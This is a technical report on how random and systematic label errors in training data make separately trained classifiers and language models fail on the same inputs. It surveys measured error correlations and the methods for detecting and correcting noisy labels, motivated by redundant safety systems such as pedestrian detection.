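| Training examples in the vote | Both fail, shared labels | Both fail, independently drawn labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Shared random flips are therefore a serious common cause of failure only for channels that follow a few labels closely or memorise them individually. If both channels average well, they fail too rarely for the shared flips to matter. Averaging does not protect against the errors caused by the instruction about people pushing bicycles.

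Two different networks may also disagree about which training examples are similar to an input. Suppose that each still votes among three, but that only some of these are the same for both:

| Examples in common | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 10.4% |

Two classifiers trained on the same dataset can therefore be nearly as good a pair as two with separate labels, provided they have different neighbours. This may help explain why voting sometimes worked in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments even when the networks differed only in their starting weights. Voting would have changed nothing if the networks had all copied the same wrong labels to the same new images.

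### All three terms in the cat-label experiment

The network in the cat-label experiment labelled about 30% of new cats "object". If someone draws new labels and trains a new network, Nakkiran and Bansal expect each cat to have a 30% chance of being mislabelled, rather than the same 30% of cats being mislabelled every time. Their preliminary experiments support this.

If they are right, a(x) is 0.3 for every cat. Cats make up 10% of the images, and for simplicity we assume that the networks make no other errors. Each network then fails on 3% of images. Two networks with independently drawn labels fail together on 9% of cats, or 0.9% of all images. This is ten times the 0.09% we would get by multiplying their failure rates, even though the flips are random and the networks share no labels. The rate is higher because both networks fail only on cats, although their failures are independent within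 that group.

The table splits the joint failures in each example into the three terms of the formula. The figures for shared labels assume that both channels respond to them in exactly the same way:

| Example | Product of failure rates | Covariance over inputs | Effect of shared labels | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People pushing bicycles, separate labels | 0.02% | 0.98% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 20% random flips, vote of three, separate labels | 1.08% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
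| 20% random flips, vote of three, shared labels | 1.08% | 0% | 9.32% | 10.4% |
| 30% of cats flipped, separate labels | 0.09% | 0.81% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 30% of cats flipped, shared labels | 0.09% | 0.81% | 2.10% | 3.0% |

Even label flips at the same rate for all inputs can produce a covariance over inputs if some kinds of input are rarer than others. Suppose again that 20% of labels are wrong at random. For nine inputs in ten, each classifier can take a vote among 15 similar examples, but for the tenth it has only three. Each classifier then fails on 1.4% of inputs. If the two classifiers are trained on separate labels, both fail on 0.11% of inputs, more than five times the 0.02% expected if their failures were independent. This happens because both are most likely to fail on the same rare inputs, where they have fewer examples to outvote the wrong labels.

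### Label noise in averages of many networks

Research on ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, separates shared from unshared label noise more formally. It mostly concerns regression, in which a model predicts a number and its error is the squared distance from the right one. For E models of the same kind, the error of the average is

error of the average = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

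Here C_self is the average squared error of one model, and C_cross is the average product of two different models' errors on the same input. C_cross corresponds to joint failure, and adding models doesn't remove it. If C_self is 10 and C_cross is 6, averaging the predictions of two models gives a squared error of 8, averaging four gives 7, and adding more never brings it below 6.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, calculated how much label noise contributes to each part. Their model is a network with two layers, in which the first keeps its random starting weights and only the second learns. The true values follow a linear rule, and each recorded value has a random error with standard deviation τ. The researchers split the network's prediction error into a bias and three variances, which come from the choice of training inputs, the starting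 weights and the label noise.

If K such networks learn from the same noisy labels and differ only in their starting weights, the label-noise part of the error of their average is

τ² · (Ψ_shared + (Ψ_single − Ψ_shared)/K)

Both Ψ factors depend on the sizes of the network and the dataset and on the regularisation. For a single network, the noise contributes τ²·Ψ_single. As K grows, this contribution falls only to τ²·Ψ_shared. Different starting weights make the networks respond differently to the wrong labels, and averaging removes these differences but leaves the response the networks share.

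The result changes if each of K networks trains on a separate part of the dataset. The label-noise contribution is then τ²·Ψ_single/K, which goes to zero as K grows, but each network sees only 1/K of the examples. For two very wide networks, splitting the data gave a lower error than sharing it when the noise was as strong as the signal, and a higher error when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. An engineer with a fixed set of labels therefore has to choose between making each network better and making the networks less dependent on each other.

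The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous, but its results closely matched simulations of the model. d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 images, where they tested how averaging affects the total error, not how it affects the part caused by label noise.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, extended this kind of analysis to models that pass over the same data many times. Each training example has one random label error, which stays the same on every pass. If all models share the dataset, the same noise term, σ², appears in the equation for a single model's errors and in the equation relating two models' errors. The term cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other, and averaging the models reduces only that difference. If each model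 had its own label errors, the term would appear only in the equation for a single model's errors, and its contribution would shrink as more models were averaged.

Despite this cancellation, label noise can affect the difference indirectly, because models with different random features respond to it differently. This indirect effect corresponds to the part of the noise that averaging removes in d'Ascoli and colleagues' formula.

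Yang and colleagues also trained language models repeatedly on the same text, using up to 100 million tokens. Averaging several models lowered the error and allowed longer training before performance got worse. With 20 million tokens, the improvement from adding models followed the 1/E pattern, and there was an error floor that more models would not remove. The experiments did not include deliberate label errors, so they support the general formula but not the result about shared noise.

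Both theories describe averages of numbers, but a safety system often compares or counts classes. A shared noise term that moves two outputs slightly in the same direction affects a comparator only if it pushes both over a decision threshold. The theories therefore show that random label errors can be a common cause of error, but they don't predict how many matching failures a pair of classifiers will have.

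### Separately drawn training sets

Nakkiran and Bansal's agreement conjecture can be used to estimate how often classifiers fail together, even when they share no training examples. It predicts that two classifiers of the same type, each trained to interpolation on its own random sample from the same source, will agree with each other about as often as either is correct. If each classifier is 90% accurate, they should agree on about 90% of test inputs.

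Tests of this claim used pairs of classifiers trained on separate parts of ordinary datasets. The claim held approximately for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel classifiers, and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks. It also held for classifiers with high error rates.

The conjecture sets a minimum for joint failure. Let e be the error rate of each classifier, j the share of inputs on which both fail, and m the share on which they give the same wrong output. Both are right on a share 1 − 2e + j, so they agree on 1 − 2e + j + m. If agreement equals accuracy, which is 1 − e, then

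j + m = e

Since m can't be larger than j, the classifiers must fail together on at least e/2 of the inputs. With two classes, all joint failures match, and the rate is exactly e/2. Two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would fail together on 5% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Each would be wrong on half of the inputs the other gets wrong, even though they had no training examples in common.

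Nakkiran and Bansal do not know why the conjecture holds. The inputs did not divide neatly into easy ones, which every classifier gets right, and hard ones, on which every classifier guesses. Such a division would have been a simple explanation, because with two classes, each classifier would be wrong on half of the hard inputs and both would be wrong on a quarter, which gives the predicted ratio. Nakkiran and Bansal also found that the agreement rate matches accuracy only on average over the test set. For an individual image, how often two classifiers agree does not reliably estimate the chance that either is right.

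The experiments do not isolate the effect of label errors. Both classifiers in a pair were trained on parts of the same dataset, whose labels came from the same procedure, so both would have learned from any systematic errors in them. In CIFAR-10, such errors can probably explain only a small part of the joint failures. The 2021 audit of ten datasets confirmed errors in only 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels, and the training labels are probably of similar quality. Most of the joint failures must then come from images that are difficult for both classifiers even when the labels are right.

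## Measured agreement between the errors of separately built models

Researchers have measured how often existing models fail together on photographs, exam questions and forecasts. They usually find more shared failures than independent errors would produce. Few of these studies examine label errors as a cause, although wrong labels can matter both in the models' training data and in the answer key used to judge which outputs are failures.

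### Measures of shared failure

Error consistency measures how much more often two models are both right or both wrong than we would expect from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies:

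expected = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The numerator of error consistency is twice the covariance of the two models' failures. If the models are equally accurate, error consistency is the correlation between their failures. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate would agree by chance, both right or both wrong, on 82% of inputs. If they fail together on 5% of inputs, they agree on 90%, and the error consistency is 0.44.

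Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a comparator would detect the difference. Other studies therefore report agreement when both are wrong, the share of joint failures in which the two models give the same wrong answer. This share doesn't show how often the models fail together. A pair that fails together on one input in a million scores 100% if the two wrong answers always match. Multiplying this share by the rate of joint failure gives the rate of matching failures.

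For models that output numbers, researchers usually calculate an error correlation. They subtract the right answer from each model's output and correlate the differences across inputs.

### Image classifiers

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers to explain why years of testing on the same images had caused so little overfitting. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.6. The average classifier was wrong on 24.4% of images, so two typical classifiers were both wrong on roughly 17% of images, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

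*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) analysed 66 ImageNet models and counted, for each pair, the images that only the less accurate model got right. These made up less than 9% of images for every pair, and less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs, so a weaker classifier made a poor backup for a stronger one.

Wrong test labels could account for much of this, because every classifier that gives the right class for a mislabelled image counts as wrong. If about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, as the 2026 relabelling found, they could contribute up to 12 of the 17 percentage points of joint failure. The real contribution must be smaller, because networks often repeat the wrong label, which counts as correct.

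Models may also share errors because some images are hard for everyone, but people would then fail on those images too. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with images unlike those that models usually train on, reports error consistencies of only 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people. The models may therefore share weaknesses that people don't have. The comparison with the ImageNet figure is rough because the test images differ.

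In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier to recognise land cover in an aerial image of farmland, using measurements at 204 wavelengths for each pixel. They kept the training and test areas apart. In one run, all ten classifiers got the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels wrong. If their errors had been independent, there would probably have been no pixel that all ten missed, even if each had missed 30% of the pixels. All ten missed the same 1,156 pixels in every one of the five runs, which used different random seeds.

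For the pixels that every classifier missed in the first run, 83% of the wrong outputs put a pixel labelled class 8 into class 15. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too similar at the measured wavelengths. But mislabelling part of a class 15 field as class 8 could produce the same result, and they report no check of the labels. No single architecture can be the cause, because every classifier missed these pixels.

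### Exam questions, forecasts and estimates

The largest comparison of language models is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by Stanford University (HELM) and one by the company Hugging Face:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models chose among wrong options at random |
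|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, more accurate pairs chose the same wrong answer more often. The regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data predicts a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The two models had no publicly stated connection.

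The baseline in the table's last column is too low, however, because exam writers often include one especially tempting wrong option. Suppose that models which get a question wrong choose the most tempting option 75% of the time and the other two 15% and 10% of the time. Two models that fail independently will then give the same wrong answer in 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of their joint failures. This equals the HELM average, even though the only connection between the models is the question itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for the possibility that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, or that some questions may be harder.

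In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have scored lower than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to forecast the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some models might have seen the outcomes in training, but the average correlation stayed almost the same when Spiro excluded the 27% of questions for which this seemed likely.

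Much of this correlation could come from the way the study calculates errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose that half the outcomes are "yes", and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is 0.04, so their errors correlate at

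0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that the models share misjudgements. Comparing the forecasts separately for questions with "yes" and "no" outcomes would remove this effect.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated, and measured their errors in powers of ten. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which by itself would make their errors correlated. After removing this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

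Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to groups of copies of each model, but no combination beat the most accurate model.

### How much difficult questions explain

Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty could explain shared errors among 130 language models. They used their own measure, CAPA, which extends error consistency by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the models' probabilities. More accurate models were more similar by this measure, even when they came from different developers.

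The researchers then sorted the questions by the share of models that got them right. If models failed together only because some questions were harder than others, their failures should be nearly independent among equally hard questions. But the average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, and slightly higher for the hardest questions. Wrong options that look plausible could still explain some of this similarity, because CAPA also assumes that models choose among wrong options at random.

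Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found more support for difficulty as an explanation. The study used statistical models that assign each language model one skill level and each question its own difficulty, and that treat answers as otherwise independent. It then looked for groups of questions that 24 language models tended to get right or wrong together for reasons beyond skill and difficulty.

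The clearest extra pattern was linked to the letter of the correct answer, largely because one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then asked each question four times with the options in different positions, and counted a model as correct only if it was right every time. The remaining pattern was marginal and depended mainly on two pairs of near-duplicate models, and possibly on Llama-3.2-1B. The test could have missed weaker patterns, and it did not account for which wrong option a model chose.

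Both studies infer a question's difficulty from the models' failures. A question with a wrong answer key therefore looks very hard, and so does one about a fact missing from every model's training text. Difficulty ratings from people who had checked the answers would separate these cases better.

### Shared training data and architecture

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study by researchers at the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, compared the errors of different kinds of model trained on the same data. One task was to predict house prices in California. The errors of all the models were positively correlated, and those of the random forest, the boosted-tree model and the generalised additive model were strongly correlated.

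The results for CIFAR-10 images were less uniform. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, as did two simpler networks, but the correlation between the convolutional networks and the other models was weak. All the models had trained on the same labels, so sharing a training set was not enough to make their errors strongly correlated. Having similar algorithms appeared to matter more. Each model trained on only 2,000 images and was tested on 500. The study did not check the labels or include comparison models trained on separate data, so it can't show how much the shared labels contributed.

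Kim and colleagues found that, among language models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to how often two models agreed when both were wrong, and a shared base architecture added about 8. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors correlated almost as strongly between models of different families (0.825) as between models of the same family (0.833).

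Goel and colleagues compared a model with the Mamba architecture, an alternative to the usual transformer, with transformers of similar accuracy. In the table, base models have had only their initial training, and instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests. Higher CAPA values mean more similar errors:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
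| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Among the base models, the two Falcon models are the most similar despite their different architectures, which supports this conclusion. The evidence from the instruction-tuned models is weaker, since the Falcon transformer is more similar to other developers' transformers than to Falcon Mamba. A comparison with a single Mamba model can't establish whether architecture matters less.

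Pretraining data and label errors partly overlap as explanations. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, so the text supplies the label. A false belief that appears on thousands of web pages is therefore a systematic label error for every model trained on those pages. Spiro found some evidence that models pick up human misjudgements in this way. Across five topics, the models' average bias correlated with that of human forecasters at 0.87 for questions from before the release of ChatGPT and at −0.28 for later ones. With only five topics, either figure could be due to chance.

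### Wrong answer keys

When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer seem to share an error. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real errors and more often agree on the right answer. Suppose that two models fail independently on questions with four options and spread their errors evenly over the wrong ones. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, close to the average error rate in the 2021 audit of ten datasets, the measured agreement changes as follows:

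| True accuracy of each model | Same wrong answer when both are wrong, correct key | Same, with 3% of the key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 33% | 73% |

At 90% accuracy, the same key errors raise error consistency from 0 to 0.2. A few wrong answers in the key can therefore make more accurate models appear more correlated, even if the models share no errors. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found this pattern, and the main analyses in both studies treat the published answers as correct. But key errors can't explain all the measured agreement. They hardly change it for less accurate models, and a key would have to be wrong on about a fifth of the questions to account for the joint failures of the Google and Writer models.

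Some researchers check the answer key for errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This method misses a wrong answer in the key if two or more models agree with it. In the results on Colombian law, for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 models matched the key, so at most 1.6% can have a wrong key that every model contradicts.

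Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how much errors in the answer key contribute. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models' estimates were close together but differed from the official answer by a factor of at least about 30. Only four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed questions. Removing all 29 lowered the models' typical shared error by 5.3%.

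Errors in the answer key therefore seem to explain only a small part of the shared error in that study. The estimate could be too high, because models may share a real mistake on some flagged questions, or too low, because the check leaves out smaller errors in the key. It measures the size of the shared error and does not cover the correlation between models or wrong labels in the training data.

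### An experiment that varies only the label errors

A brief literature search found no experiment that changes only the type of label error and measures how often separately trained models fail on the same inputs, though one may exist. Studies of label noise types, such as the one by Islam and colleagues, usually compare the accuracy of different training methods instead.

A suitable experiment would train two image networks with different architectures, both from random starting weights so that pretraining could not make their errors similar. In both the random and systematic conditions, 20% of the training labels would be wrong, and all the mislabeled images in a class would get the same wrong label, such as "dog" for cats. In the random condition, every image would have a 20% chance of being mislabeled. In the systematic condition, the researchers would choose a visually distinct quarter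 of each class and mislabel 80% of the images in it. The two conditions would have the same transition matrix and differ only in which images were mislabeled.

The networks would train on the same images, with either the same label errors or errors drawn separately for each network by the same procedure. Another pair would train on correct labels, to show how often the two architectures fail together only because some images are hard. All the networks would be evaluated on the same test set, with labels that several people had checked.

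The results should depend on whether the networks average the labels of similar images or reproduce the local share of wrong ones, as in the cat-label experiment. Each condition would therefore need networks stopped early and networks trained until they had memorised every label. The table gives the expected share of test images on which both networks fail, leaving out failures that would occur even with correct labels:

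| Label errors | Labels | Networks that average | Networks that reproduce the local share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn separately | 0% | 4% |
| Random | Shared | 0% | 4–20% |
| Systematic | Drawn separately | 25% | 16% |
| Systematic | Shared | 25% | 16–20% |

The lower end of each range applies if the two networks respond to the shared labels independently, and the upper end if they respond identically. If networks that share random errors fail together on clearly more than 4% of images, then random label errors can make models fail together, as systematic ones do. A result near 4% would mean that different architectures are enough to prevent two networks from making the same random errors on the same new images.

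This experiment would show what effects label errors can have, but not how many of existing models' joint failures they cause. To measure that, researchers could correct the labels in a real training set, retrain a pair of models on it, and count how many of their joint failures disappear.

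## What removes each kind of error

The simplest way to correct slips is to have several people label each photograph and keep the majority label. If three annotators each get 10% of two-class labels wrong, independently of each other, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

This assumes that every image is equally hard. The table adds two cases in which a single annotator gets 10% of labels wrong. In one, a tenth of the images are blurry, and annotators mislabel 40% of these and 6.7% of the rest. In the other, annotators make no slips, but their shared instructions give the wrong label for a tenth of the images.

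| Annotators | All images equally hard | A tenth of images blurry | Faulty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 2.1% | 10% |

Enough votes would eventually correct the labels on the blurry images too, because their error rate is below the tipping point, but no number of votes would correct the errors caused by the faulty instruction. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) list annotation guidelines among the sources of label errors and point out that definitions change. Doctors have redefined sepsis over the years, so many labels in older datasets no longer fit the current guidelines.

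Human errors are partly random and partly systematic. In CIFAR-10N, a majority vote of three workers lowered the error rate from 17% or 18% to about 9%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on every image, voting would have lowered it to roughly 6% to 8%, depending on how often two mistaken workers chose the same class.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, gives each annotator a separate transition matrix and estimates the matrices together with the true labels. The usual procedure starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then uses those rates to weight the votes, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

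*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) shows why accuracy can be measured without any true labels when there are two classes and three labellers. Three labellers can vote in eight ways, and the frequencies of these patterns add to 1, which leaves seven independent numbers. If the labellers' errors are independent within each class, there are also seven unknowns: the share of one class, and each labeller's accuracy on each of the two classes. The equations have exactly two solutions, which are the same except that the classes are swapped. Anyone who knows that the labellers are usually right can pick the correct one.

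The calculation is short if each annotator is equally accurate on both classes. Let A₁₂ be the share of images on which annotators 1 and 2 agree, and let c₁ be twice the first annotator's accuracy minus 1. Then

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1) · (2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If every pair agrees on 82% of images, c₁ is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%.

The formula requires the annotators' errors to be independent given the true label. Suppose their instructions give the wrong label for 5% of images, and each annotator departs from the instructions at random 10% of the time. Every pair still agrees on 82% of images, so the model's estimate of their accuracy is 90%. Their actual accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%, or 86%.

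Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also derive a test for whether labellers' errors are correlated. When they are, the solution for the share of one class almost always contains a square root that doesn't simplify, which is impossible for a share of a finite sample. They expect the test to have limited practical use because real labellers' errors are nearly always slightly correlated. The test would also miss the faulty instruction in this example. The votes are distributed as they would be if the annotators were independent and the instruction were right, so no analysis of the votes alone can reveal the error.

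### Correcting the loss

An engineer who knows the transition matrix can train on the noisy labels and correct for their errors. One method applies the matrix to the network's outputs before comparing them with the recorded labels. Suppose annotators miss 30% of pedestrians and never label one that isn't there. If the network gives a frame a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian, the frame should have a 0.7 × 90% = 63% chance of being labeled "pedestrian", so the algorithm compares 63% with the recorded label. The fit is then best when the network's unadjusted outputs equal the true probabilities.

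Another method, which Natarajan and colleagues derived for two classes, changes the loss, the measure of mismatch that training minimises. Let ℓ(ped) and ℓ(none) be the losses of the network's output against the two labels. With the same error rates, the corrected losses are

recorded "pedestrian": (ℓ(ped) − 0.3 · ℓ(none)) / 0.7

recorded "no pedestrian": ℓ(none)

A frame with a pedestrian gets the first loss 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The average is ℓ(ped), the loss that the correct label would give. This removes the threshold shift from 50% to 71% that these error rates would otherwise cause. But it also makes training more sensitive to chance, because the formula divides by 1 − r+ − r−, which approaches zero as the labels become uninformative.

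Some methods estimate the matrix from anchor points, which are examples that almost certainly belong to a particular class. If a set of frames certainly shows pedestrians, the share of them recorded as "no pedestrian" is r+. Ma and colleagues note that real datasets often lack reliable anchor points.

Even a perfectly accurate matrix does not correct a systematic error within a class. Suppose half of all frames contain a pedestrian, and the 1% of all frames that show people pushing bicycles are all labeled "no pedestrian". Then r+ is 2%, and the correction lowers the threshold on the noisy labels from 50% to 49%. The network still outputs "no pedestrian" for people pushing bicycles, because none of those frames is labeled "pedestrian".

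A separate matrix for each input would describe this error correctly, but the noisy labels alone are not enough to estimate those matrices. The share of "pedestrian" labels, q(x), depends on the true probability p(x) and on the two flip rates. If all three can vary from one input to the next, the labels determine only q(x). For example, if 20% of a certain kind of frame have the label "pedestrian", this could mean that 20% of the frames contain a pedestrian and every label is right, or that all of them do and annotators miss 80%. Both explanations produce the same labels, however much data there is. Assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong on every kind of frame would exclude the second explanation, but a faulty instruction violates that assumption.

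Zhu and colleagues (2026), working on X-rays, therefore add a small set of images that have both a noisy label and an expert's. They use this set to estimate the flip rates, then use those rates to correct labels in the large noisy set where the estimated q(x) is safely above or below the threshold. For the remaining images, they either ask experts to label the most informative ones or draw provisional labels at random during training. The method can learn flip rates only for kinds of image that the experts have seen. If a kind makes up one image in a thousand, a thousand expert labels will include about one example of it.

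Much less expert labelling is needed when the same error affects every image. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers annotators who tend to draw outlines too wide or too tight. Its method trains a network on these outlines, measures how far the network's boundaries lie from correct ones on average, and moves all the boundaries back by that distance. Yao, Zhang and colleagues call it "almost impossible" to correct such a bias without any correct outline for reference, but they found that one correctly outlined image was enough. A single image would not reveal an error confined to a rare group.

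### Networks that screen the labels

Other remedies, such as confident learning, use a model's predictions to find suspect labels. Co-Teaching does this during training with two networks, each of which selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest for the other to train on. The number of examples selected depends on the noise rate, which the user has to supply. Because the networks start from different weights, each can correct some of the other's chance mistakes.

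Suppose 90% of cat photographs have the right label, the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, and both networks have learned these proportions. A correct label then has a loss of −ln 0.90, or about 0.1, and a wrong one has a loss of about 4.5, so the filter separates them easily. Now suppose an annotator marks 95% of poodles as cats. For a poodle, the wrong label has a loss of 0.05 and the right one has a loss of 3.0, so the filter keeps the wrong labels and discards the few right ones. A second network doesn't help, because it has learned the same pattern from the same labels.

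Other detectors also need a wrong label to stand out from its surroundings. Goswami and colleagues describe SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of the most similar examples, and several methods that flag labels to which a trained model gives a low probability. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that the best results usually came from averaging a model's predictions on its own training examples and comparing the recorded label's score with that of the highest-scoring other label. In their tests, each method flagged as many examples as there were errors, a number that is unknown in practice.

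Screening works well when errors are scattered and not too common. In Islam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Co-Teaching was 1 to 2 points more accurate than ordinary training at noise rates of 10–12%, and 3 to 5 points more accurate at 17–22%. It was much less accurate than ordinary training at nearly 50% noise, when many of the wrong labels were for the same class. DivideMix, which treats suspect examples as unlabelled and replaces their labels with the networks' predictions, was less accurate than ordinary training at every noise rate they tested.

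Ma and colleagues' medical benchmark shows how the remedies fare on errors that nobody added deliberately. The first column of results is for tissue images with 50% artificial errors, which fall on images at random. The other two are for retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+) and chest X-rays (CheXpert) with the errors of their original labelling. CheXpert's training labels come from a program that reads radiologists' reports. The figures are average accuracies over the last five passes through the training data:

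| Method | Approach | Artificial errors | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.5% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| T-Revision | estimates a transition matrix | 53.1% | 57.8% | 33.6% |
| VolMinNet | estimates a transition matrix | 54.0% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| Co-Teaching | screens labels | 86.5% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix | screens and replaces labels | 82.4% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
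| SCE | uses a more tolerant loss | 56.2% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR | limits memorisation | 59.1% | 67.9% | 38.0% |

Co-Teaching gained 30 points on the artificial errors but lost 2 or 3 on the real ones. Eight of the ten methods in the benchmark did worse than ordinary training on both real datasets. The other two, SCE and CDR, which neither screen labels nor estimate a matrix, did slightly better.

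Besides the real errors, another possible reason is that the classes in these datasets are very unequal in size. On a set of skin images with unequal classes and 20% artificial errors, Co-Teaching scored 73% and ordinary training 80%. Networks learn rare classes slowly, so even correct labels for them have a high loss at first. Co-Teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. When Ma and colleagues gave DISC, another screening method, separate thresholds for each class and some protection against early memorisation, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. Much of the original shortfall in accuracy therefore came from the screening method rather than from labels that could not be repaired.

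If an engineer screens the data for two redundant models in the same way, both can lose the same rare class, even if all its labels were right. Average accuracy understates how much this fault matters.

A screening model trained on other labels has a better chance of finding systematic errors. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) automatically check annotations with two general-purpose image models, Segment Anything and OpenCLIP, which have not learned the annotators' instructions from the dataset. But driving companies also use models to produce labels, and if one model labels the data for both channels, its errors become a common cause of failure.

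### Audits by a different rule

People can find a systematic error by checking labels at random, provided that they judge by a different rule from the original annotators. If an error type affects a share f of all labels, n random checks meet it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an error affects 0.1% of labels, 2,995 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one affected label. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the share of labels affected. The experts who reviewed ImageNet took 67 seconds per image, and at that pace 3,000 checks take about 56 hours.

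Finding an error is easier than recognising that it belongs to a type. If an error type affects 0.1% of labels, auditors who check 3,000 labels will find three examples on average. If another 1% of labels contain random slips, those three will be among about 33 errors, and the auditors must notice what the three have in common, such as a person pushing a bicycle. To have a 95% chance of finding at least two examples, they need to check about 4,700 labels. If a dataset has ten such error types, each affecting 0.1% of labels, auditors who check 3,000 labels have only about a 60% chance of finding at least one example of each.

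The rule auditors use to judge labels matters more than the number of auditors. If each label gets one check and half of the auditors share the annotators' mistake, the audit needs twice as many checks, and if all of them share it, no number of checks will reveal it. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives an example requirement that a developer send 20% of the data to other suppliers, who verify that all road lanes have correct annotations. Another company is likely to catch careless mistakes, but it will approve a systematic error if it receives the same instruction. The developer should therefore also tell it what the labels are for, such as "mark everyone whom the car must not hit".

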